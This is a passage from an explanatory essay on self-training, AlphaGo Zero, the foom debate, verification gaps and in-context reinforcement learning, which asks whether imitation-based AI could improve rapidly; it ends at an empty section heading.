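Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the model's own attempt and $R$ is its reward. If $R$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong attempts drop out. With $\rho$ as the share of attempts that are correct, this leaves

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \rho\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y\text{ correct}}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

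Cloning the correct attempts would move the network's parameters in the direction of the average on the right, so for any one problem the two methods push the parameters the same way. The directions also match across many problems if the model attempts each one equally often and the developer keeps every success. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) gives a related argument for rewards of +1 and −1, with an extra assumption about where right and wrong answers differ.

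The match is exact only until the first update, after which the samples come from a slightly older model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that strictly online training would need new samples after every step. Self-training usually takes many steps on one batch, so each round is offline reinforcement learning, as it was for the robots that practised between rounds. The claim that an imitator could take off through self-training therefore relies on reinforcement learning, even if the code only trains the model to copy text.

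*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses how much a policy improves after a full round of imitating its own successes. Suppose a policy presses two buttons equally often. One succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the policy succeeds half the time. The better button produces 90% of the successes, so a policy that imitates them presses that button 90% of the time and succeeds 82% of the time. Another round raises the success rate to 89%, but it can never exceed the better button's 90%.

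Russo proves that such a step, done exactly, never makes the policy worse. At each decision, the relative improvement is at least the square of the success rates' standard deviation divided by their mean. In the button example, this is $(0.4/0.5)^2$, or 64%, which matches the rise from 50% to 82%. If the buttons instead succeed 50.5% and 49.5% of the time, a round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Self-training is therefore fast when some of the model's choices are much better than others, and slows down as the model becomes consistent.

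Luck doesn't affect whether a given text solution is correct, so a model can improve more per round of imitation on text than on tasks where luck affects the outcome. After one round, a model that perfectly imitated its correct solutions would always solve every problem it had ever solved. Later gains would have to come from problems it had never solved or from applying what it learned to new ones.

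Real training falls well short of this. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 73 counting problems and tested it on 300 others. Some runs used self-training, and others used GRPO, a common online method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

| Training | New samples from the improving model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 67.3% |
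| Self-training, one round | None | 66.9% |
| Self-training, three rounds | Twice | 70.1% |
| GRPO | At each of 300 steps | 77.8% |

Repeating the loop recovered about 30% of the gap between one round of self-training and GRPO. GRPO drew more samples in this comparison, but it also led by 8 to 9 points in two others where both methods drew the same number. Unlike self-training, GRPO also learns from failed attempts. Chaudhry also trained on 100 problems, about a third of them hard, and only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that self-training kept were to hard problems, so the model was mostly practising what it could already do. These results come from one small model and one artificial task, so the gap may be a different size in larger systems.

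### AlphaGo Zero imitates its own search

Filtering can only select the best of what a model already produces, while *expert iteration* also improves the outputs before the model imitates them. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced the method under this name in 2017, using the board game Hex. The model guides a slow search that finds better moves than its first guesses, then learns to imitate those moves. This improves its first guesses, which makes the next search stronger.

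DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero applied the same idea to Go that year. Previous versions of AlphaGo had started by cloning human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started with a random network and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. A *Monte Carlo tree search* then simulates 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that have a high probability under the network or have gone well in earlier simulations. The share of simulations that go to each move becomes its new probability, $q_a$. These new probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own.

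The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules decide the winner, $z$. Training then reduces the loss

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the network to predict the winner, the middle term is the behaviour cloning loss with the search as demonstrator, and the last term keeps the parameters small. So AlphaGo Zero learned by online reinforcement learning in which nearly every update trained the network to imitate the search.

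In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. It played that match on a single machine with four specialised chips, but its training took far more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, one machine would need about twelve years to play 4.9 million games in sequence. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run around 1,500 games at a time.

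Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This clone played better at the start and remained better at predicting human moves. The self-taught player copied a search that kept improving, and it soon became much stronger than the clone, beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Because both networks had the same design, the comparison largely isolates the effect of whose moves they copied.

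A second run used a larger network and lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games. These are the final ratings:

| Player | Source of training data | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Self-play, with human data and hand-made features | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | Self-play | 3,055 |
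| AlphaGo Zero with search | Self-play | 5,185 |

Search added more than 2,000 points even after 40 days, so the network still had a much better player to imitate. When a model only filters its own attempts, the teacher's lead over the student tends to disappear quickly.

The loop also corrected its own errors, unlike the repeated search on a fixed set of StarCraft II games. Each round produced new games with real winners, so if the network overrated a move, the program played it, lost, and learned from the loss.

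*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) generalises the method beyond games. *Amplification* uses many calls to a model to produce a better decision than one call could. *Distillation* then trains the model to reach that decision directly. In Go, the search is the amplification step. For a personal assistant, a person could use a team of copies of a model, giving one the calendar, another the budget and a third the travel plans, and combine their answers. The next model would be trained to imitate the team's combined answers, and a team of copies of that model would produce still better ones.

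Christiano proposed this as a route to AI that is both powerful and safe, but it is also a theory of how an imitator could pass human level. It works only if the team makes better decisions than its members in every round. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that a simulated game of Go always has a winner, even when both players play badly, so the result checks the network against reality. A team of assistants that breaks down a question about tax law gets no such check, and its members may share a misunderstanding.

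### Did Go show that a fast takeoff is likely?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side. As he recalled it, Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge and a wide market of specialised components to prevent rapid gains by a single project. AlphaGo Zero learned without centuries of human Go knowledge, used a simpler design than earlier versions and came from one laboratory.

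Yudkowsky also emphasised speed. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. His original argument had relied on AI systems improving their own design, which AlphaGo Zero didn't do. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but said people had still needed centuries to learn it.

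Hanson answered that the dispute concerned abilities as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of the many simple tools from computer science that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists. In his view, broad systems solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, so finding another good tool is little evidence that a single team could overtake everyone else. He thought human-level AI would take centuries at the past rate of progress, averaged over all fields.

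Yudkowsky's case mixes two kinds of speed. The three days were one training run, but the two years also included DeepMind's redesign of the program. When Silver and colleagues tested some of those changes separately, a newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and combining the program's two networks into one added about 600 more. People made these improvements, so the two years don't measure how fast a self-training loop improves without human help.

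Language models have since weakened Hanson's argument about complexity, because one fairly simple design has learned to write programs, translate and discuss medicine. However, these models gained their breadth by imitating a huge amount of human writing, and AlphaGo Zero used no such accumulated knowledge. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a loop of search and imitation can pass human level within days when the rules are known and a program can check the result. Nobody has yet shown that such a loop can produce broad ability without human data.

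### Language models gain for a few rounds

Repeated tests on language models show a similar pattern with different methods and tasks. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran STaR and ReST-EM for five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose and then declined with both methods, possibly because the training data became full of easy examples. With a new method that gathered more solutions to hard questions, accuracy rose in all five rounds, but by less each time.

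*EvoCoT* (2025) combines self-generated reasoning with reinforcement learning. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of maths tests rose from 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds and did not improve in the third. A 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then fell to 52.9. A weaker model, Llama3.1-8B, improved slightly in the first round but got worse in the next two, perhaps because it couldn't write good reasoning even when given the answers.

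A precise verifier doesn't prevent this levelling-off. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite formal proofs, for example to make them shorter, and a program can check these proofs exactly. Results peaked after two or three rounds. Later rounds seemed to find few really new rewrites once the model had learned the most common and useful ones.

Some methods limit how far a model can improve because their target is fixed. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that a family of "self-play" methods for language models is a form of imitation learning, in which the model learns to match fixed demonstrations rather than beat an opponent. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained for six rounds, its average score on four general tests stopped rising after the third round. These methods differ from the self-play in AlphaGo Zero, where the standard to match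 kept rising.

More problems can keep the loop useful for longer. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains software agents in repeated rounds and stops when their performance on a separate set of tasks levels off. With 101 source tasks, the final agent solved 32.0% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, compared with 32.6% with 400 tasks and 33.3% with 1,000. Having about ten times as many tasks supported more rounds but raised the final score by only 1.3 points.

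A loop can also improve a model's answers without further training. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), models such as GPT-5 mini build on feedback from their earlier attempts at test time. On one set of competition problems, they gained an average of 16.7% in the first 20 rounds and 2.2% in the next 30. These rounds use much less compute than training runs, but the gains slow down in the same way.

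These experiments mostly use small models, and several start from models that were already heavily trained. A larger project could collect more problems and refresh its samples more often. But the pattern counts against a takeoff driven by repetition alone. If each round took one day and the gains ran out after three rounds, the model would improve quickly for three days and then stop until people supplied something new.

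### Checking an answer can be easier than finding it

A developer who has no answer key can ask the model to judge its own attempts. This might seem circular, but people often recognise a good solution they couldn't have produced. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the possible gain with the *generation–verification gap*:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the average score of the answers that model $f$ writes, and $J(f_g)$ is the average score of those that model $g$ approves. The gap between them, $J(f_g)-J(f)$, is the improvement from filtering. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose 40% of its answers are correct, and it approves 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then $0.32/(0.32+0.18)=64\%$ of the approved answers are correct, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If the model approves wrong answers as often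 as correct ones, the gap is zero.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models before any instruction training. On school maths problems, filtering didn't help the smallest models, even though they solved some of the problems. With some methods of judging answers, larger models removed a bigger share of their remaining errors, and this share seemed to grow in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute. That growth would be useful but not explosive, since each tenfold increase in compute would add about the same amount to the share.

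The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it stayed below one point at every model size, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering, but by a lot. One 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised the share of correct answers by 17 points. The smaller models couldn't reliably check a Sudoku solution, even though checking one is easy in principle.

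*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found a threshold on logic puzzles. A 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely rose, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a 4-billion-parameter model's rose by nearly a third. The paper estimates that a model must already solve about 30% of these puzzles for its own judgements to help more than they mislead. A model that rises past such a threshold could start to improve much faster, although the 30% figure comes from a single task.

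When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Models from 7 to 72 billion parameters levelled off at a similar rate, so larger models didn't get more useful rounds, although they gained more per round on some measures. Some of the early gain came from learning to present answers in the required format, which improved scores without improving the reasoning.

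A likely reason for the levelling-off is that training removes only the mistakes a model can detect. Song and colleagues also found that when they allowed many attempts per question, later versions solved fewer questions than earlier ones. The model had become more reliable on its usual answers but had lost some rare correct ones. Using a stronger model as judge would widen the gap again, but the weaker model would then be learning from a better teacher, which the best available model doesn't have.

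Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training can't add information a model lacks, but it can make hidden knowledge easier to use, which they call *sharpening*. In one version, the model generates many answers, scores each by the probability it gives to the complete answer, and is trained to produce the highest-scoring one directly.

Picking the most probable of several complete answers can beat choosing the most probable word at each step. Suppose a model starts an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between ten explanations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. It starts with "No" 40% of the time and always continues with the same explanation, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Choosing word by word gives a "Yes" answer, even though the most probable complete answer starts with "No". In tests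 with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues found that picking the most probable of 50 complete answers often beat choosing word by word. Training could then build much of the benefit into the model, so that it no longer had to write 50 answers each time.

The most probable answer isn't always correct, and if it is a myth, sharpening makes the model more likely to repeat it. Sharpening can go no further once the model always gives the answer that the original model rated most probable. Huang and colleagues prove that sharpening by imitation requires an original model that already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement, though it still aims for the answers that the original model rates best.

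### What happens without a filter?

If a developer trains each model on unfiltered outputs of the previous one, quality tends to fall, which researchers call *model collapse*. A word that makes up one in a thousand words of human text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words. If the next model learns only from a sample that lacks the word, the word is permanently lost. Rare facts and unusual styles can disappear in the same way, and each model's errors become training data for the next. These losses also accumulate with real datasets, but they affect much rarer things because the datasets are far larger.

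This worst case assumes that each generation's data replaces everything before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that quality stays roughly stable if developers keep the original human data and add the new outputs to it. In a simple mathematical model, error grew with every generation when new data replaced old data, but stayed below a fixed limit when the data accumulated. Developers can easily keep their human text, so model collapse is a poor reason to think AI progress must stop as machines write more of the internet.

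But keeping human data only prevents decline. To improve, the model needs a way to select its better outputs. A reliable verifier can do this, and Song and colleagues describe it as one of the most effective protections against collapse as well. A verifier doesn't fully protect variety, since the model in their experiments still lost rare correct answers. The developer can counter this by making more attempts at hard problems and keeping different solutions to the same problem.

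### Where the loop could run fast and far

AlphaGo Zero had a verifier that was never wrong, a search that could improve on its network's choices, and an opponent that became stronger as it did. Each attempt was also cheap. A loop that lacks one of these can still help, but it tends to slow down or depend on people for new material. The main fields differ a great deal:

| Field | How to check an attempt | Where harder problems come from |
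|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules, instantly and exactly | An opponent that improves too |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker, exactly | Open problems and generated statements |
| Programming | Tests, which may miss faults | Existing software and generated tasks |
| Competition maths | Known final answers | A limited stock, plus generated problems |
| Factual recall | Outside records | New facts, which the model can't work out |
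| Robot tasks | Sensors or people, in real time | New places and objects |
| Business strategy | Results, months or years later | Plentiful, but hard to score |

Formal mathematics comes closest to Go. A model can attempt millions of proofs without a person checking them, and it can search before it answers. However, a proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is important, so the developer needs another way to choose worthwhile problems. The search is also harder than in Go, because a proof can introduce any new idea at any step, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

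Programming has more economic value but weaker verifiers. If the tests miss a fault, self-training rewards programs that contain it, and more rounds can make the problem worse. Testing a small program takes seconds, but testing a large system may take hours. In AI research, a program can also score a new training method, but a serious experiment may take weeks.

For self-training to cause a broad takeoff, skills gained in fields with good verifiers would have to carry over to fields without them. The *SWE-growth* results are discouraging. When the number of source tasks rose from 400 to 1,000, the agent got better at repairing software, but its score on TerminalBench, which tests other command-line work, fell from 17.7% to 16.1%. This is only one small drop in one project, but more practice at repairing software didn't reliably improve even a closely related skill.

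## Can a model learn by imitation how to keep learning?

Imitation can teach a network to improve by trial and error on simple tasks, such as finding a hidden square in a dark room, while its parameters stay fixed. It is much less clear whether an imitator could discover how to do things that nobody it copied had done, as people and reinforcement learning algorithms can. No experiment so far has shown an imitator doing this.

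Whether a model can learn to keep learning affects how fast its capabilities can grow, because a self-training loop works only while someone keeps retraining the model. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. It points out that most language models lack this ability and remember nothing from one conversation to the next.

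Suppose each of 100 discoveries depends on the one before, and a model can absorb a discovery only through training. The series takes 50 years with a new model every six months, but 100 days if the model is updated every night. A model can also read about recent discoveries in its *context*, the text it has available while it works. Much of the dispute is about whether this reading can replace training.

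### Copying a skill and copying the learning

In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that an imitator can copy what a learner knows but not how it learns more. His examples of real continual learners are the human brain, the chess program AlphaZero, and the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games using a neural-network version of Q-learning. Each has a way to choose its next action and a way to permanently change its *weights*, or parameters. Each can build new skills on earlier ones for a very long time, even with no expert to copy.

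Byrnes is concerned with continual learning as a way to gain new understanding. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the years of learning in between. He thinks many people instead treat continual learning as a problem of lost information, which longer contexts or better notes would solve.

Byrnes then imagines a developer who records a deep Q-network as it learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The developer trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the recorded moves, and then freezes its weights. The transformer might play as well as the deep Q-network did in the recording. But if the deep Q-network ran for another 10 million moves, it could find new strategies. Byrnes says the transformer would not find them, even if its context could hold all 10 million moves.

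His reason is that training can only find something in its *hypothesis space*, the set of possibilities it searches. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program. One of these is the deep Q-network, including its rule for changing weights, so with enough data the imitator would find that program and keep improving as the Q-network does.

Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, containing only the functions a transformer can compute in a *forward pass*, one trip through the network's layers that produces one move or token. Training picks the function that fits the recording best. The deep Q-network changes its weights millions of times, and each change builds on earlier ones. The transformer would have to reproduce the result of those changes with fixed weights, using only its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes for each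 input.

Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out. A system that does so is running the original learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, and is no longer imitating.

Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which a developer removes all linear algebra from a language model's training data and then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Nobody has run this experiment, but he predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books or develop the subject further.

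Byrnes's argument is narrow. He does not claim that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He also leaves open how much of a current model's ability comes from imitation, and whether a larger system built around a language model could learn continually. By his definition, a program that repeatedly retrained a model on the model's own outputs would be a continual learner, although he doubts that such a closed loop would produce useful new concepts.

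### How much learning fits in a forward pass?

Transformers can do some learning in their activations. Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), showed how a layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights. Take the simplest case, in which a learner has $N$ examples of an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$ and wants a weight $w$ so that $wx$ predicts $y$. Starting from $w=0$, one gradient step on the average of half the squared errors, with step size $\eta$, gives a prediction for a new input $x$ of

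$$wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i x)$$

A transformer's attention layer can compute the same sum. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input and uses the results to weight the earlier outputs. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and $\eta$ is 0.4, the step gives $w=2$, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. The layer has in effect learned to double its input, although none of its own weights changed.

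More layers can carry out more steps, so a transformer with 100 layers might manage around 100 steps in one pass. Byrnes accepts that this kind of learning could imitate what people work out in a minute, but doubts that it could imitate months of study.

One critic replied that this limit comes from the transformer's design rather than from imitation. A *recurrent* network, which carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next, has no such limit on how many updates it can make in a row. Byrnes agrees that a billion of these numbers could in principle do what another network's billion weights do. He expects that training would never find such a solution in practice, or that it would run far too slowly. He has not proved this prediction, and it is the weakest part of his case.

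### Notes, rewards and old knowledge

A language model can write out its reasoning as a *chain of thought*, and each token becomes input for the next forward pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore run a calculation through a million layers in sequence. Because of this, several critics suggested that a model could write out an explanation of a new idea and build on it later.

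Byrnes replies that the notes only make the textbook longer. On each pass, the model has to make sense of the books and its notes with the same weights as before. Some ideas build on earlier ones, as eigenvectors build on matrix multiplication, so if the subject takes more steps to understand than the network has layers, better wording won't help. A person who studies the same books for weeks changes her brain as she goes, and the early chapters become easy.

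The model doesn't start completely afresh each time, because a transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and looks them up later. But each layer can look up only results from the same depth or below. The final layers' results get back to the first layer only through the token the model chose, and a choice from 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits. A long explanation can carry much more. The bottleneck Byrnes describes is real, but Byrnes hasn't shown how narrow it is, which depends on how much understanding a model can put into text that its early layers can use quickly.

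Reinforcement learning might widen it. If a task is long enough that a model has to learn something along the way, rewarding success also reinforces writing notes that help the model later. One critic expects such training to work but to be inefficient. Byrnes doubts that it can produce open-ended learning at all. Even if it did, the model would have acquired the skill through online reinforcement learning, so its success wouldn't show that pure imitation is enough.

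Another critic accepted much of the argument but questioned how much it matters for AI research. Statistics, machine learning and performance engineering are already mature fields, and models know them from pre-training. Many improvements to AI might need only new combinations of this knowledge. Similarly, Byrnes suggests that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code, about a century of non-stop reading, might not need to learn anything new to do programming tasks that take people eight hours.

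If this is right, a model with fixed weights could speed up AI research for some time before it needed concepts that weren't in its training data. The limit would start to matter when one new concept had to build on another. Nobody knows how soon AI research would reach that point.

### An imitator that learns as people do

In a debate with Byrnes, a proponent of imitation as a route to safe AI suggested training a system only to imitate people, but over much longer periods. Because people learn, a faithful imitation would have to learn too. The system might update its own weights while it worked, using an update rule it had learned by imitating people.

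Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle if engineers first wrote down a family of learning algorithms that included the human one. Imitation could then find the algorithm that best matched a person's behaviour. But he considers such searches impractical because testing each candidate requires a long training run. He estimates that even ambitious searches have covered only about 100 bits of possible variation, while storing a 5,000-character program takes 40,000 bits without compression.

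He also asked whether an imitator that had seen AlphaZero rise from a rating of 0 to 2,500 could reach 3,500 on its own. The proponent thought a future imitator could, if it had a simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Such an imitator might not learn much faster than the system it copied. The proponent conceded that nobody could say what a faithful imitation of a person would do after 1,000 years, since no person has lived that long.

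### Training on records of learning

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that solve new tasks without changing their parameters, by using a record of their own actions and observations. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022) tried to produce such an agent by behaviour cloning, using a reinforcement learning algorithm that was still learning as the demonstrator.

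In *algorithm distillation*, researchers run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and record all its attempts, from the first poor ones to the later good ones. They then train a transformer to predict each action from a history that covers several attempts. Because the algorithm improves as it trains, the transformer must choose slightly better actions than those it has just seen to predict accurately.

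In one test, Dark Room, the agent searches a 9-by-9 grid for an invisible goal. It knows only its own position and gets a reward at the goal, which stays in the same place across 20-step attempts. In a harder version, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, whose possible positions make 6,561 different tasks. The researchers also used a 3D water maze in which the agent sees only images. They collected 2,000 learning histories for each version of Dark Room and 4,000 for the maze.

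With its weights frozen, the transformer improved over repeated attempts at new tasks in all these environments. It reached near-optimal results on the key-and-door tasks, although it had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. A transformer that imitated only expert play mostly failed to improve, so the improvement depended on the records of learning.

The transformer also needed fewer attempts than the algorithm it copied, but this isn't strong evidence that it learned a better method. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from each history, so the transformer copied a learner that seemed to improve ten times as fast. The original algorithm still performed slightly better in the end.

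### What did the transformer learn?

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* argues that the tasks were too simple and too similar to show that the transformer had copied a learning algorithm. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals. An agent could succeed with a simple rule: if a recent attempt ended in a reward, go back to where it ended, and otherwise wander. The model trained to imitate experts would fail because its training data contained no unsuccessful attempts, so it never learned what to do when no reward came.

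The transformer's short memory fits this explanation. Laskin and colleagues found that it needed a context spanning two to four attempts to learn well. By the end of a 1,000-attempt test, nearly everything the agent had done was outside its context, and it was relying on a few recent successes.

A formula from Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, helps explain what happens. For a perfect imitator, the probability of an action $a$ after a history $x$ is

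$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\sum_M P(M\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,M)$$

Here $M$ stands for a possible task. The imitator estimates which task it is facing and then acts as the original algorithm would in that task. If the agent has just found the goal in Dark Room, only one task remains possible, and choosing the remaining actions is easy. The formula is no help with a task unlike any in training.

If the imitator sees the entire history, the formula reduces to running the original algorithm, because that algorithm also chooses its actions from the history. This would be real learning, but Byrnes says a transformer can't do it for millions of steps. If the imitator sees only a few attempts, it relies mostly on recognising the task.

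A slot-machine test is better evidence that an imitator can copy a learning rule. A transformer had 100 pulls to find which of ten arms paid best. The odd-numbered arms usually paid more in training. In the test the even-numbered arms usually paid more, yet the transformer did almost as well as the algorithm it had copied. But that algorithm only has to store an average reward and a count for each arm, 20 numbers in all, whereas a deep Q-network has at least hundreds of thousands of weights.

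Later results on more varied tasks partly answer the complaint that the earlier tasks were too similar. In 2023, Kirsch and colleagues randomly transformed one task's images and actions to make it look like many tasks, and reported that the imitator could then learn quite different ones. A defender of this research also pointed Byrnes to OmniRL, which was trained on computer-generated tasks and adapted to standard tests it had not seen, though it did not outperform good reinforcement learning agents built for those tests.

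Byrnes's critic cited a graph from Kirsch and colleagues. Byrnes objected that it didn't show the imitator outperforming anything in its training data, and the critic agreed. Byrnes compares the imitator to someone who beats a video game's final boss in two tries after watching a friend take 20. That person has learned how to beat the boss, but not necessarily how to learn. Byrnes makes the same objection to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which uses a network better suited to long histories.

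The source of the histories matters too. In a test with safety limits, *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared real learning histories with artificial ones, made by adding random mistakes to a good policy. Models that imitated the artificial histories failed to generalise to unfamiliar situations. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) also treats the choice of histories as critical, because a model's data can determine whether it memorises, recognises the task or actually learns. This is discouraging for language models, because published text mostly leaves out failed attempts.

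### Longer memories and changing weights

An agent's context limits how much experience it can use. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent an external memory so that it didn't have to keep whole attempts in its context. Ma and colleagues instead used a second network that compresses old experience into a fixed number of memory tokens and updates them whenever the context fills up.

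One test used slot machines with an interruption. The agent pulled arms 50 times, went through meaningless steps without reward, and then had 50 more pulls on the same machine. An ordinary imitator with a short context lost what it had learned and had to explore again. One with a long context handled 50 meaningless steps, the number used in training, but did much worse with 100 or 200. The agent with compressed memory matched the original algorithm in both longer tests.

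Compressed memory therefore helped the agent keep what it had learned for longer than its training required, but the agent still inherited its demonstrator's weaknesses. On the key-and-door tasks, Ma and colleagues found that a poor source algorithm limited the performance of both their method and ordinary algorithm distillation. The method from Lee, Xie and colleagues' *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* scored higher, but it trains on the best action for each situation, which a developer often doesn't know.

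Other systems change their weights after the initial training. In *context distillation*, a model sees extra text, such as a manual, and a second model learns to give the same answers without it. *R$^3$L* (2026) describes the objective as matching the first model's outputs, which makes it behaviour cloning. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (February 2026) speeds up a similar transfer with a separate network trained to produce the weight change almost instantly.

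In end-to-end test-time training, a model keeps training on the text it is reading. SEAL, from MIT, has a model write its own training material and rewards it when that material improves later results. In all these systems except algorithm distillation and its relatives, the weights change after training:

| Method | What changes during use | What the method trains on | Is it imitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
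| Algorithm distillation, with or without compressed memory | Context or memory | Actions of an algorithm as it learns | Yes, of online reinforcement learning |
| Lee and colleagues' method | Context | The best action in each situation | Yes, of an expert |
| Context distillation | Weights | Answers of a model with extra text | Yes |
| End-to-end test-time training | Weights | The next token of the text it reads | Yes, with an update procedure built by engineers |
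| SEAL | Weights | Rewards for useful training material | No, it uses reinforcement learning |

Context distillation and test-time training show that a system can keep imitating after its initial training. They don't refute Byrnes, because engineers supplied the procedure that changes the weights and the system didn't learn it by imitation. But the source of the procedure matters little for the speed of progress. If nightly imitation of new text let a model understand and extend new ideas, it could do so before a successor was trained. Absorbing a manual falls well short of that, and the model would still need a source of new ideas.

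### An experiment that could decide the dispute

Byrnes proposes a direct test of algorithm distillation. Researchers would record a reinforcement learning algorithm on a task but stop well before it reached its best performance. They would train an imitator on the incomplete record, freeze its weights and let it practise. Suppose the recording ends when the algorithm scores 100 points in a game, and the algorithm later reaches 300 if it continues. If the imitator rose steadily to 250 instead of staying near 100, it would have learned something about how to improve and not only how to play.

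Laskin and colleagues came close to this test when they gave their transformer examples of mediocre play and it improved until it played nearly optimally. But its training data already included optimal play, from histories in which the original algorithm had learned to reach other goals.

A small improvement over the recording wouldn't settle the question either, because imitators can outperform their demonstrators by averaging out mistakes, as the chess networks did. Researchers could check for this by training another imitator on the same attempts in random order. If only the imitator trained on the original order kept improving, it would probably have learned from how the algorithm changed over time.

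Success in even one small game would refute the claim that imitation can't copy open-ended learning, but it wouldn't show that the method could work for science. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the method might still work with a larger network, a longer memory or more varied histories.

The linear algebra experiment would be more relevant to language models but also more expensive, because it requires training a capable model from scratch on carefully filtered text. Ordinary test scores can't replace it. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, points out in a talk on continual-learning benchmarks that people usually discuss how smart AI agents are rather than how much they learn. To measure learning, researchers would have to test the same model before and after it gained experience, and compare its progress with that of a model that had only kept notes.

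## Did language models improve faster once online reinforcement learning was added?

Since 2024, language models have improved roughly twice as fast as before on a broad index of ability, and more than twice as fast on long programming tasks. Online reinforcement learning probably explains much of the speed-up, but we can't tell how much from the dates alone, because developers changed several other things in the same months. Experiments that start from one fixed base model are better evidence. In these experiments, reinforcement learning produced large gains in mathematics and programming within days, and other models then acquired much of the gain through imitation, which took little compute.

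OpenAI used reinforcement learning for GPT-4's preference training before releasing the model in March 2023. OpenAI reported that this stage barely changed GPT-4's exam results, so the model's knowledge and problem-solving came mainly from text prediction. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used *reasoning model*. Such a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and its developers train it with much more reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check.

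### Two records of the pace

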